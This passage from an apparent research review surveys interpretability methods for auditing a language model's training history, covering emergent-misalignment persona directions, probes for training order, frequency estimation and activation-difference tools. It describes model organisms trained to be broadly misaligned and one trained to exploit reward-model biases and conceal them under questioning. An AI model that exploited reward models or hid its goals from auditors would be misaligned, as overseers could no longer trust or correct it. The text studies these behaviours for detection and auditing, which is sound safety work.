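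The random control is also a weaker test than it appears. A random subspace of eight dimensions out of 5,120 contains on average 0.16% of an activation's squared length. The persona subspace may contain far more, so projecting it out could disturb the activation much more than projecting out a random one. Nadaf did not run a control that removed a matching share of the squared length. Projecting the persona subspace out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misalignment (interval 17% to 52%). Either the trained model has other ways of producing the same behaviour or the projection works less well after training. All of these results come from one model and from LoRA fine-tuning.

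### Different bad data, similar directions

If training uses a structure the model already has, training on different bad datasets may use the same one. Nadaf examined three published models fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Nadaf removed a component common to the shifts that fine-tuning had caused in their activations, and the remaining shifts still pointed largely the same way, with a sharing index of 0.90. The same calculation on matched random adapters gave 0.11. This is a fairer baseline than pure chance (0.014) because removing a common component leaves some correlation even when the models share nothing else.

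The shared direction, like the toxic persona, is therefore poor evidence of which data an auditor's model was trained on, although it can still be some evidence that the training included bad data.

An auditor also learns little about whether a batch of data is bad by finding that the first update on it moves the model towards misaligned answers. Nadaf calculated how far the first update on insecure code would shift the model's preference towards such answers, and compared this with the update on the same code framed as teaching material. The insecure version produced a larger shift in 69% of the groups of prompts, but the average difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both versions. Relative to the size of the update, ordinary, harmless chat produced a larger shift than either.

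Looking at the weights instead of the activations may not help. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight updates from different narrow tasks also have high cosine similarities and lie in shared subspaces. Models interpolated between two such tasks remained harmful.

In October 2026 Haseeb and Tahir extended the comparison to attention heads, using three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on the same three kinds of advice. They copied each head's output from a misaligned model into the original one, and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Three random draws of five heads would have about 0.001 heads in common on average, or about 0.014 if the draws were limited to the six layers where all the top heads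 were found.

The heads also affect behaviour. Replacing each model's top five heads with the original model's versions cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers gave rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another, they restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers.

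Some of this agreement may come from the method. Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written, and the final tests used only nine prompts. The three models also shared starting weights and a training recipe. The shared heads may therefore reflect how Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was organised before fine-tuning more than the data that followed.

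*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides the main evidence against full convergence. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap between directions after whitening, which rescales activation space so that dimensions with large variation do not dominate. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If activations typically vary by 10 along the first coordinate and by 1 along the second, dividing by those amounts gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. In Qwen2.5-32B, whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest whitened cosine between directions from any two of the four datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice.

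For comparison, directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The gap suggests that the part of the direction that differs between datasets contains information about the data. Ablation supports this. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing the insecure-code direction had no such effect.

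These results contradict Nadaf's less directly than they appear to, because Nadaf compared how fine-tuning shifted each model's activations, while Drake and Eberstadt compared the difference between misaligned and aligned answers in each model. An auditor could try to identify the fine-tuning data from the part of a direction that the models don't share, but would first need to know how much that part varies between runs on each dataset. Drake and Eberstadt measured this variation only for insecure code. They also had to take the code direction from a LoRA model and the other three from fully fine-tuned models. This difference in method is unlikely to explain the pattern, though, because the largest overlap was between directions from different methods.

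### How training reaches the direction

An experiment by Nadaf suggests that training can make a model use a direction without changing the weights along it. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradients during fine-tuning, so that the matrices that write to the residual stream could not change along it. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction, and the model learned most of the narrow task.

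A model's activations along a direction r can change even if the weights that write to r do not. A layer component adds Wz to the residual stream, where z is its internal activity and W is its output matrix, so its contribution along r is r·Wz. The restriction stops r·W from changing, but z can still change because earlier layers can write to other directions that feed into it. If r·W stays at (2, 0) and z changes from (1, 3) to (4, 3), the contribution along r rises from 2 to 8. The projection that did prevent misalignment acted on the activations, so it blocked every such route. The two experiments also differed in which weights they trained, seven types of matrix in one and two in the other, so the type of restriction may not be the only reason their results differed.

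An auditor who compares the weights before and after a training stage could see almost no change along the misalignment direction, even if that stage produced the misalignment. In the published misaligned models, the persona component made up 0.3% of the size of the total weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.

Nadaf tried two other weight edits after training, and both failed. The first was meant to remove the standing tendency while keeping the ability to portray a bad character, but it damaged that ability at least as much as the tendency. The second projected the subspace out of the output matrices. Injecting the persona vector into the edited model still brought misalignment back at the same strength as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay in the space that the edit should have cleared.

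All three edits relied on the assumption that a direction in activations corresponds to the same direction in the output matrices. These weight directions overlap the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. The fine-tuning changes are concentrated in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf did not edit after training. The failures show that this way of translating activations into weights does not work, but a different edit to the weights still might.

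Whether training shifts a model's activations towards the persona direction also depends on the fine-tuning method. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned and its activations shifted towards the direction. With full fine-tuning on the same data, 0.3% of answers were misaligned and the activations shifted away from the direction. The activations also shifted away under full fine-tuning on secure code, so the method seems to explain the reversal. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. An auditor who attributes a shift towards the direction to the data alone may be overlooking the effect of the fine-tuning method.

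Interventions during training can have the opposite of the expected effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, while subtracting random directions lowered it to between 15.5% and 19.4%. They suggest that training compensated by shifting the activations further along the persona direction. Projection removes any component along the direction, so training cannot compensate in this way, which may be why Nadaf's experiment had the opposite result.

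### Following the direction back into pretraining

Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from a model that had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiments can't show whether pretraining created the subspace or post-training created or sharpened it. The subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's assistant character, with a cosine of 0.565, which is consistent with a role for post-training.

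Drake and Eberstadt looked for the direction in a Qwen2.5 model from before post-training. It distinguished misaligned from aligned answers with an AUROC of about 0.89, while controls with shuffled labels stayed at chance. But steering the pretrained model along it mostly made the text incoherent. Inserting a persona direction into a different model that shared only its pretraining produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The pretrained model seems to represent the persona but can't reliably express it. Drake and Eberstadt point out that this doesn't show the direction came from human writing, because recent pretraining data can include text written by already aligned models.

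In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for trait vectors at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue stories about a character with or without a trait, such as being evil or sycophantic, and calculated the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The representations may have formed even earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text. Vectors from these early checkpoints could also steer the final chat model.

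Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists through all of training, but the geometry supports a weaker claim. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is far more than chance would produce in a space of thousands of dimensions, but only about 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the later one. That small component may be why the early vector steers the final model. In a second open model, Apertus-8B, vectors for evil from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version, although vectors for other traits mostly still worked.

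The early dates also depend on which property the researchers tracked. Using the same OLMo model, Maruyama and Pace found that their earliest harmfulness directions made the chat model incoherent or failed to control its refusals. Directions extracted from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards had modest effects, and those extracted after post-training had much larger ones. Maruyama and Pace compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared how characters behave. A model could learn one of these distinctions well before the other.

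Post-training then changes how strongly the model responds to steering. In OLMo, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning weakened steering only for the impolite vector. Steering with the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened at the next stage, DPO, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. For these traits, the representation seems to have come from pretraining, and most of its suppression from preference training.

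A later training stage can also introduce a response that was absent at earlier stages. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend studied an open copy of a model organism built on Llama-3.3-70B. The model was first trained on documents describing the biases of reward models, then trained with DPO to exploit those biases, and finally given red-team training that taught it to resist questions about them. Hoffend ran the same concealing and confessing answers through a checkpoint from each stage and measured how much more strongly four sparse-autoencoder features responded to the concealing answers.

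| Feature | After documents | After DPO | After red-team training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Boilerplate self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Feature absent from the base model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Feature whose sign differs from the base model | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two features linked to deflecting questions barely distinguished the answers until red-team training, so that stage is the obvious candidate for the cause. But Hoffend chose the four features from 43 that had already distinguished concealment from confession in an earlier analysis of the organism. That choice may favour features that matter at the end of training. The answers also come from a dataset whose name matches the red-team stage. If the final checkpoint trained on those same answers, the features may be responding to familiar text rather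 than concealment. Hoffend did not steer or ablate the features, so their effect on behaviour is unknown. Steering them at all three checkpoints, and measuring them on answers that the last stage had not used, would help separate these explanations.

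## What activations record about training order and data

An auditor without an earlier checkpoint has to work from the finished model alone. The many-to-one argument shows that a direction can lose information about training, but not how much it loses in practice. In several experiments, researchers have used a finished model to recover part of its training history, including the order in which it learned things and roughly how often a word appeared in its training data.

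### A direction that tracks training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, gave made-up names to 16,000 famous people so that a model could not use pretraining to recognise them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on questions and answers about one group after another, such as when a person was born. The model went through each group's data five times. They then asked the finished model a question that was not in the training data, such as what one of the names means, and recorded its activations just before the answer.

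Averaging the activations for each group gives six centroids, c₁ to c₆. The researchers calculated the difference c₁ − c₆ in two training runs, with four test questions each, and averaged the results to get a single axis. The six centroids fell along this axis in the exact order of training. The method nearly guarantees that c₁ and c₆ are far apart in those two runs, but it doesn't force the other four centroids into order. The centroids also fell in order in two further runs that weren't used to calculate the axis. A random arrangement of six groups would match the training order one time in 720.

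The lines of centroids from separate runs were roughly parallel, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model. Fine-tuning would then have moved each group's activations along it, much as misalignment training seems to do with the persona subspace.

Individual names are harder to date than group averages because the groups overlap. Linear probes still distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probes had not been trained on. Groups from neighbouring stages were harder to distinguish. The probes did no better than chance on a model trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, or on one with no fine-tuning, so they were detecting an effect of training order. The result also held for Qwen2.5 models and, at about 85% accuracy, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model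 fine-tuned with LoRA.

If the probe is equally accurate for early and late training, its 90% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favor of whichever it predicts. A linear direction in a finished model can therefore provide strong evidence about the model's training history.

The signal also persisted through 30 more epochs of training on all six groups mixed together. The probes were still about 63% accurate, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.7. That is weak evidence about one name, but evidence from many names can be combined. If an auditor knew that 100 names had entered training together, and the probe's errors were independent, a majority vote would identify the right stage more than 99% of the time.

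### Recency, amount of training and confidence

A group's position on the axis depends on more than when the model first trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier groups as a seventh stage, that group's centroid moved to the recent end. Some of the groups that originally followed it moved too, and their order sometimes reversed. Training one stage for 15 epochs instead of five also moved its centroid further towards the recent end. An auditor who finds a set of facts at that end therefore can't tell whether the model trained on them late or a lot. Recency and amount of training don't fully explain the axis either, because the original order was still visible after the 30 mixed epochs, when all six groups were equally recent and had received equal training.

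The axis might instead measure the model's confidence. The short post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that, in the same Llama model, a linear map from the activation at a token could predict the logit the model had given that token one step earlier. The R² was above 0.6 in most of the later layers. If the model predicts recently learned data better, a direction for prediction accuracy would also put the groups in order.

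Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested explanations of this kind by training new probes on early and late names matched on statistics such as activation size, output entropy and the likelihood of the preceding tokens. At most token positions, matching reduced accuracy only slightly more than discarding the same amount of data at random. This is evidence against a simple confidence explanation, but they matched each family of statistics separately, and a combination might explain more.

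The probes were much worse at dating individual training examples. In another experiment, every name appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage containing a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed the signal completely. An auditor might be able to use probes to tell when a model was trained on a topic, but probably not when it was trained on a particular document.

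The learning rate sets the size of each update. Krasheninnikov and colleagues kept it constant, but developers usually lower it during training. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) tested finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. In one model with 610 million parameters, the learning rate dropped by a factor of 100 after 70% of training. The model did best on batches from before the drop, not on the last ones. They found that the best-retained period depends on weight decay and batch size too, so an auditor who uses the strength of a trace to judge how recently a model saw the data needs to know these settings.

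### Pretraining order in a model's likelihoods

Pretraining order also leaves a trace in the probabilities a model assigns to text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this trace to test whether one model derives from another. They correlate the position of passages in the first model's training order with the likelihood the second model assigns to them. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model should show no correlation except by chance, and they can calculate exactly how often chance would produce a given result.

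The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can detect them by using many passages. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. *Pythia* (2023) had found that training order had little effect on which passages a model could recite word for word. The two results are compatible, because a small change in likelihood rarely decides whether a model can recite a whole passage.

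The test also revealed a probable error in the documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, which says the model was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicate documents. The model's likelihoods instead followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). An auditor would like to draw similar conclusions about values, but the method requires the candidate training data in its original order. It also uses the model's output probabilities, so it does not show that a direction in the activations contains the same information.

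### Estimating how often a term appeared in pretraining

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, used the quality of linear representations to estimate how often terms occurred in the training data. They studied 25 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation they fitted a linear map

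o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation for the subject (Miles Davis) at a middle layer and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object (trumpet). They measured the quality of a map mainly by its causality, meaning how often they could use it to edit the subject's activation so that the model named a different musician's instrument.

Causality correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with the logarithm of how often subject and object occurred together in the training data. On average it exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 2,000 times for OLMo-7B, 1,100 for GPT-J (an older open model) and 4,400 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations that reached the threshold early in pretraining had good maps by then. The quality of the map therefore seems to reflect how much relevant data the model had seen, but an auditor could not use it to determine when the model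 saw that data.

Merullo and colleagues then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often each object occurred in the data. Its inputs were the scores for the linear maps and the model's accuracy and log-probability on each fact. For relations it wasn't trained on, about 70% of the forest's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The mean error was 2.1 on a natural-log scale (a factor of about 8), compared with 4.2 (a factor of about 67) without the scores for the linear maps. Estimates of how often a subject and object occurred together were hardly better than guessing the average.

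The researchers also trained the forest on one model and tested it on the other, after adjusting for the total amount of training data. The table shows the share of object counts that the forest estimated within a factor of ten.

| Basis for the estimate | Trained on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Trained on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the linear maps | 65% | 49% |
| Log-probability and accuracy | 42% | 41% |
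| Average frequency | 31% | 41% |

The method transferred well from OLMo to GPT-J, but the improvement from GPT-J to OLMo was smaller than the variation between held-out relations (about 12 percentage points). Even partial transfer matters for the idea of using reference models. A causality score is a proportion of successful edits, so an auditor can compare it across separately pretrained models without mapping one activation space onto the other.

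Individual estimates could be badly wrong. For GPT-J, the forest estimated that the constellation Boötes occurred 974,550 times, when the true count was 2,817. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the forest estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and only 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

A value would be harder to study than a fact because it's unclear what to count. Merullo and colleagues left out non-factual associations, such as the one between pilots and men, partly for this reason. A researcher can search a dataset for Princess Diana, but couldn't use a list of words to find every example that might teach a model to flatter its users.

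### Differences in geometry that probes miss

Training history can also affect how a network arranges its activations without affecting what a probe can read from them. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned 5 to 9 first, and both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, which Mutlu counted as matching behaviour.

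Mutlu compared the matched networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs at a given layer. It ignores rotation and overall scale, and a value of 1 means that the arrangements are identical. The history score is one minus the average CKA of two layers:

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2

For example, if the two layers had CKA values of 0.90 and 0.82, the score would be 0.14. The matched pairs averaged 0.139 and disagreed on about 3% of test images. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates on identical batches, so training the networks on the same data for that long did not make their activations converge.

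Linear probes were almost equally accurate on the two networks in each pair. When Mutlu trained a new probe on each network's activations, accuracy within a pair differed by an average of 0.09 percentage points with 500 labelled examples per digit and 0.58 points with 50. Each probe adapts to the geometry of its own network, so two probes can do equally well on networks that arrange the digits differently. An auditor who compared only the probes' scores could wrongly conclude that the networks had the same history.

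A high history score shows that two networks differ, but not which network learned which digits first. Mutlu also reports no pairs that learned the digits in the same order but with different random batches. Without such pairs, it is unclear how much of the 0.139, if any, comes from chance variation in training.

Other traces fade quickly. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) repeatedly reset the least active units of small networks during training, then measured how fast copies of these networks learned a new task. Immediately after a reset, the networks differed clearly from networks that had never been reset. After 100 or 200 further updates, the measurement showed no detectable difference between them.

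### From facts and digits to dispositions

All of these methods need some known history for calibration. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had to know the training stage of thousands of names to fit their probes, Merullo and colleagues needed word counts from a model with public data, and Mutlu needed a second network with the same starting weights. An auditor could get some of this from reference models whose history is known, but whether results about facts and digits apply to dispositions would still be uncertain.

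One reason for doubt is that each made-up name appeared in both the training data and the test question, so seeing the name could trigger whatever the model had stored about it. The unrelated questions that reveal emergent misalignment contain no such cue. Averaging may also help less. A hundred names from one training stage are separate items with the same history, but a hundred prompts that test for flattery measure the same disposition repeatedly, so their errors may not cancel out.

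There is some evidence that training on harmful data leaves a trace after a model has learned to refuse. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took Qwen1.5 models of three sizes, trained some of them on 1,000 harmful examples, and then gave all of them the same safety training. Afterwards, both groups complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it would promote in the output, to get the top 20 words at several layers and points in each answer. Without knowing which model had produced the words, a judge counted those that named a harmful goal or method relevant to the request.

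Models with the harmful training had higher average counts at all three sizes. The largest average difference was 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine lists. Each group of models processed its own refusals, which may have been worded differently, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Running identical text through both groups would remove this effect. The groups also differed in how much training they had received. A third group, trained on 1,000 harmless examples before the safety training, would show whether the harmful content mattered.

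When Yang and colleagues later trained all the models on harmful examples, those with the earlier harmful training began complying sooner. This could matter to an auditor assessing how easily further training would undo a model's safety training, but the auditor may not need the model's history to find out. Hofmann and Mäder found that adding a summary of a network's past to measurements of its current state did not improve predictions of its future learning, although they had only six test histories and could have detected only a large improvement.

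The DangerLens experiment compares groups of models whose histories the researchers knew, and does not try to infer a single model's history. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that narrow fine-tuning can leave activation differences that reveal the subject of its data, but identifying the subject is different from showing when a disposition arose.

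A direct test would start with many copies of one base model. Researchers would train each copy to have two narrow dispositions, such as flattering users about their poetry and refusing harmless questions about cooking, one after the other in random order. They would then train it on both datasets mixed together, with a falling learning rate, until each disposition was equally strong whether it had come first or second. Next, they would train a probe to predict the order from the activations, for example whether the flattery came first, given activations on poetry prompts. They would test the probe on dispositions left out of its training, so that it could not succeed by memorising which activations belonged to which dataset.

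If the probe were right 63% of the time, as with the names after mixed training, the experiment would need about 90 test models for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing at the usual 5% level (one-sided). Training the probe would take more models, and the probe would also have to beat a predictor that used only behaviour rates and log-probabilities. In some copies, the first dataset should be three times as large as the second, to check whether the probe labels the larger dataset as the later one.

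The researchers could then replace one of the narrow dispositions with emergent misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice, and test the probe on both medical and unrelated questions. If the probe worked only on the medical questions, the activations would probably be recording when the model learned about the topic. If it also worked on unrelated questions where the model misbehaved, that would be much better evidence that an auditor could tell when the model acquired the disposition itself.

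## Comparing activations before and after training

If the auditor has a copy of the model from before the suspected training, they can also search for changes without first finding a direction. They run the same text through both copies and subtract one set of activations from the other. Any difference is an effect of the training in between.

### What each subtraction isolates

A difference of means keeps the model fixed and varies the text to isolate a property such as harmfulness. Comparing two models keeps the text the same and lets the weights differ:

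δ(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x)

Here h_before(x) and h_after(x) are the two models' activations at the same layer and token of text x. Subtracting h_before(x) from h_after(x) gives a vector that combines everything that changed during that interval of training, so it doesn't isolate a single property. The subtraction makes sense only if the later model started from the earlier one's weights, since separately pretrained models may use different coordinates.

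A simple equation connects the two subtractions. If δ₊ is the average of δ over the examples with a property and δ₋ is the average over those without it, then

d_after − d_before = δ₊ − δ₋

A shift that is the same on all text cancels out of d, the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless answers. Suppose harmful answers average (5, 4) before training and harmless ones average (2, 0), so that d = (3, 4). If training adds (1, 2) to every activation, the averages become (6, 6) and (3, 2), but d is still (3, 4), and only comparing the models before and after training reveals the change. If training instead moves the harmful average to (8, 8) and leaves the harmless one unchanged, d doubles to (6, 8), but an auditor who compares the models only on harmless answers will find no difference.

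### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues designed the Activation Difference Lens to find shifts that appear even on text unrelated to the training. They ran 10,000 passages of general web text through both models and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each passage. They then averaged δ over the passages at each position, which gave five vectors. Averaging removes most of the variation between passages and leaves the shift that training produced in all of them. When they extended the analysis to the first 128 tokens, the later positions generally carried less information.

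To find out what a vector represents, the researchers translated it into tokens with a technique called Patchscope. They gave the model a prompt that repeats each item after an arrow (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends with a question mark. This pattern leads the model to repeat whatever comes last. They then replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. If the vector represents baking, for example, those tokens should be words about baking.

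The result depends on the scale, so they tried 30 scales and had a language model pick the one that gave the most coherent set of tokens. They also used three versions of the prompt and kept only the tokens that ranked high in all three, because the words in a prompt can influence the output.

Finally, the researchers steered the fine-tuned model by adding the average activation difference at every token position while it answered 20 ordinary requests. They used about the highest strength that kept the answers coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice started promoting high-growth stocks.

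### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as the claim that professional bakers use butter straight from the freezer. Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice had made six others broadly misaligned. Another six had learned to give hints about a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned to express a love of cats.

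An agent based on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered answers and had to describe what each model had been trained for. It could also send a few prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A comparison agent saw only unsteered answers but could send up to 50 prompts. Another language model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
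|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A score of 2 requires only the rough topic, which makes the 91% less impressive. For the model trained on bad medical advice, "medicine" would be enough, even if the agent didn't notice that the advice was bad. The agent also knew that the model had been fine-tuned, so the test doesn't show how often it would invent a topic for a model that hadn't been. But the advantage over chatting is large, and it was larger with a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, which succeeded on 97% of the models with the activation differences and 12% without them.

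Unlike the toxic persona direction, the activation difference can indicate what the bad advice was about. The Patchscope tokens for the financial model included "stocks", "options" and "investments", which would help an auditor tell whether the source was financial or medical advice. The tokens are less useful for detecting the misalignment itself, since the agent, given only the tokens and steered answers, reliably noticed something wrong with the data or the behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

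The cat-loving model is the most instructive case for questions of origin because its training data consisted only of number sequences, written by another model that loved cats. The Patchscope tokens still included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without sending any prompts. In one description, which received the top score, the agent wrote that the model had been fine-tuned for content about cats and pets. This is right about the model's disposition but wrong about its data. An auditor who searched the training set for cats would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the number sequences didn't cause the preference. The activation difference reflects what the model learned, which usually resembles the data but doesn't have to.

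### Why the trace appears on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model that represents cake all the time will predict each document slightly better. The training data contains no text on other subjects, where this would make predictions worse, so training doesn't correct it.

They tested this by undoing the shift along one direction. Let r be the average difference divided by its length. As the fine-tuned model reads a text, they replace its activation along r with that of the original model and leave the rest alone:

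h̃ = h_after + [(h_before − h_after)·r] r

For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8), h_before = (2, 1) and h_after = (9, 2). The two activations project to 2 and 7, so the intervention subtracts 5r = (3, 4) and gives (6, −2), which projects to 2. The rest of the change from fine-tuning, which is at right angles to r, remains.

If the explanation is right, the intervention should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. The first effect appeared in all three models tested, each fine-tuned on three sets of false facts. The second appeared in the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but control vectors had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning had changed this model so much that restoring the original activations along any direction was disruptive.

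The researchers made each control vector by taking the difference between the original model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens of chat text. Because these vectors come from the model's own activations, they are better controls than random vectors, which may point in directions the model hardly uses. The control vectors had little effect in the other two models.

The experiment supports the overfitting explanation, but it measures only how well the model predicts text. It doesn't show that the shift along r makes the model believe the false facts. The shift could be a by-product of the same training, in which case removing it would leave the beliefs intact.

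### Mixing in unrelated data

If a constant theme causes the trace, adding documents on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models on 40,000 documents about a false fact, mixed with varying amounts of web text. Even 4,000 added passages substantially reduced the trace. With 40,000, no agent averaged a score above 2. With 80,000, steered text was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than ordinary answers were, although a few relevant tokens still appeared for the Qwen model.

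Adding only 4,000 passages removed the trace in the Llama model, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of the false belief as their traces faded. A model can therefore hold a belief learned from a narrow dataset while the activation difference shows little sign of that dataset.

The same is true of misalignment. When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the bad medical, financial and sports advice, the traces weakened, but the models still gave misaligned answers. The subject of the advice affected the misalignment rate far more than the mixing did. An auditor can't judge how strong the disposition is from the strength of the trace, or conclude from a faint trace that the training had little effect.

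Researchers usually train model organisms on a single theme, while a developer's fine-tuning data is often more varied, so the success rate in real audits is probably lower than 91%. Minder and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data into a model organism's training as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

### Broad training and late training

Chat training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, covers many subjects and tasks. Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their chat versions and found no clear trace. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases, with meanings such as "under the condition", at a single token position in a Qwen model. They couldn't tell whether the phrases came from the chat data, because the developer hasn't released it.

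Training that was broader than the cake documents but narrower than chat gave an intermediate result. The trace was almost absent in three models adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. An agent with the activation differences and no prompts still described the training better than the chat-only agent did with 50 prompts. The first agent lost most of this advantage when allowed five prompts, because it often asked the models to describe images it could not send and then abandoned a correct idea.

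The order of training matters too. An auditor may have the original pretrained model but no copy from just before the suspected fine-tuning. The average difference over the whole period is then the sum of the differences over its stages:

δ_total = δ_chat + δ_narrow

Minder and colleagues tested this by comparing pretrained models with chat models that had later been trained on false facts. The false-fact training left a somewhat weaker trace than when they used the original chat model as the baseline, but the agent's scores did not differ significantly. This narrow training dominated the difference in activations, even though chat training had changed the model's behaviour far more broadly.

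Comparing a model's activations with those of its pretrained version helps an auditor who suspects a narrow final stage of training and lacks a checkpoint from just before it, but it can mislead an auditor who is investigating an earlier stage. Suppose a model learns to flatter users during chat training, and a company then fine-tunes it on recipes. The activation difference from the pretrained model will point to cooking, and the auditor may blame the recipes for the flattery. With a copy from between the two stages, the auditor could compare activations before and after each stage, but might find nothing readable in the comparison for chat training.

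### Traces in the output probabilities

A trace of fine-tuning that is faint in the averaged activations may still be readable in the logits. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' logits. They listed the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 unrelated texts, then counted how often each token appeared on these lists. A token can be counted even if it remains unlikely, so the method can detect small changes among words that the model would almost never produce.

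Kocher and colleagues tested the new method on a model trained on false facts about cake, with up to twice as much unrelated data mixed in. At every ratio, it found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and led an agent to better descriptions. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they translated the older method's activation differences with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to a vector. Minder and colleagues had found the logit lens less informative than Patchscope. Both methods might do worse on subjects with a less distinctive vocabulary than baking.

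Kocher and colleagues also examined a model organism like the one Hoffend studied, trained to hide its 52 false beliefs about what reward models rate highly. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models give higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would have to work out from the word "chocolate" alone what the model believed about it.

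The choice of text also affected which beliefs appeared. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who uses only English web text could miss both beliefs.

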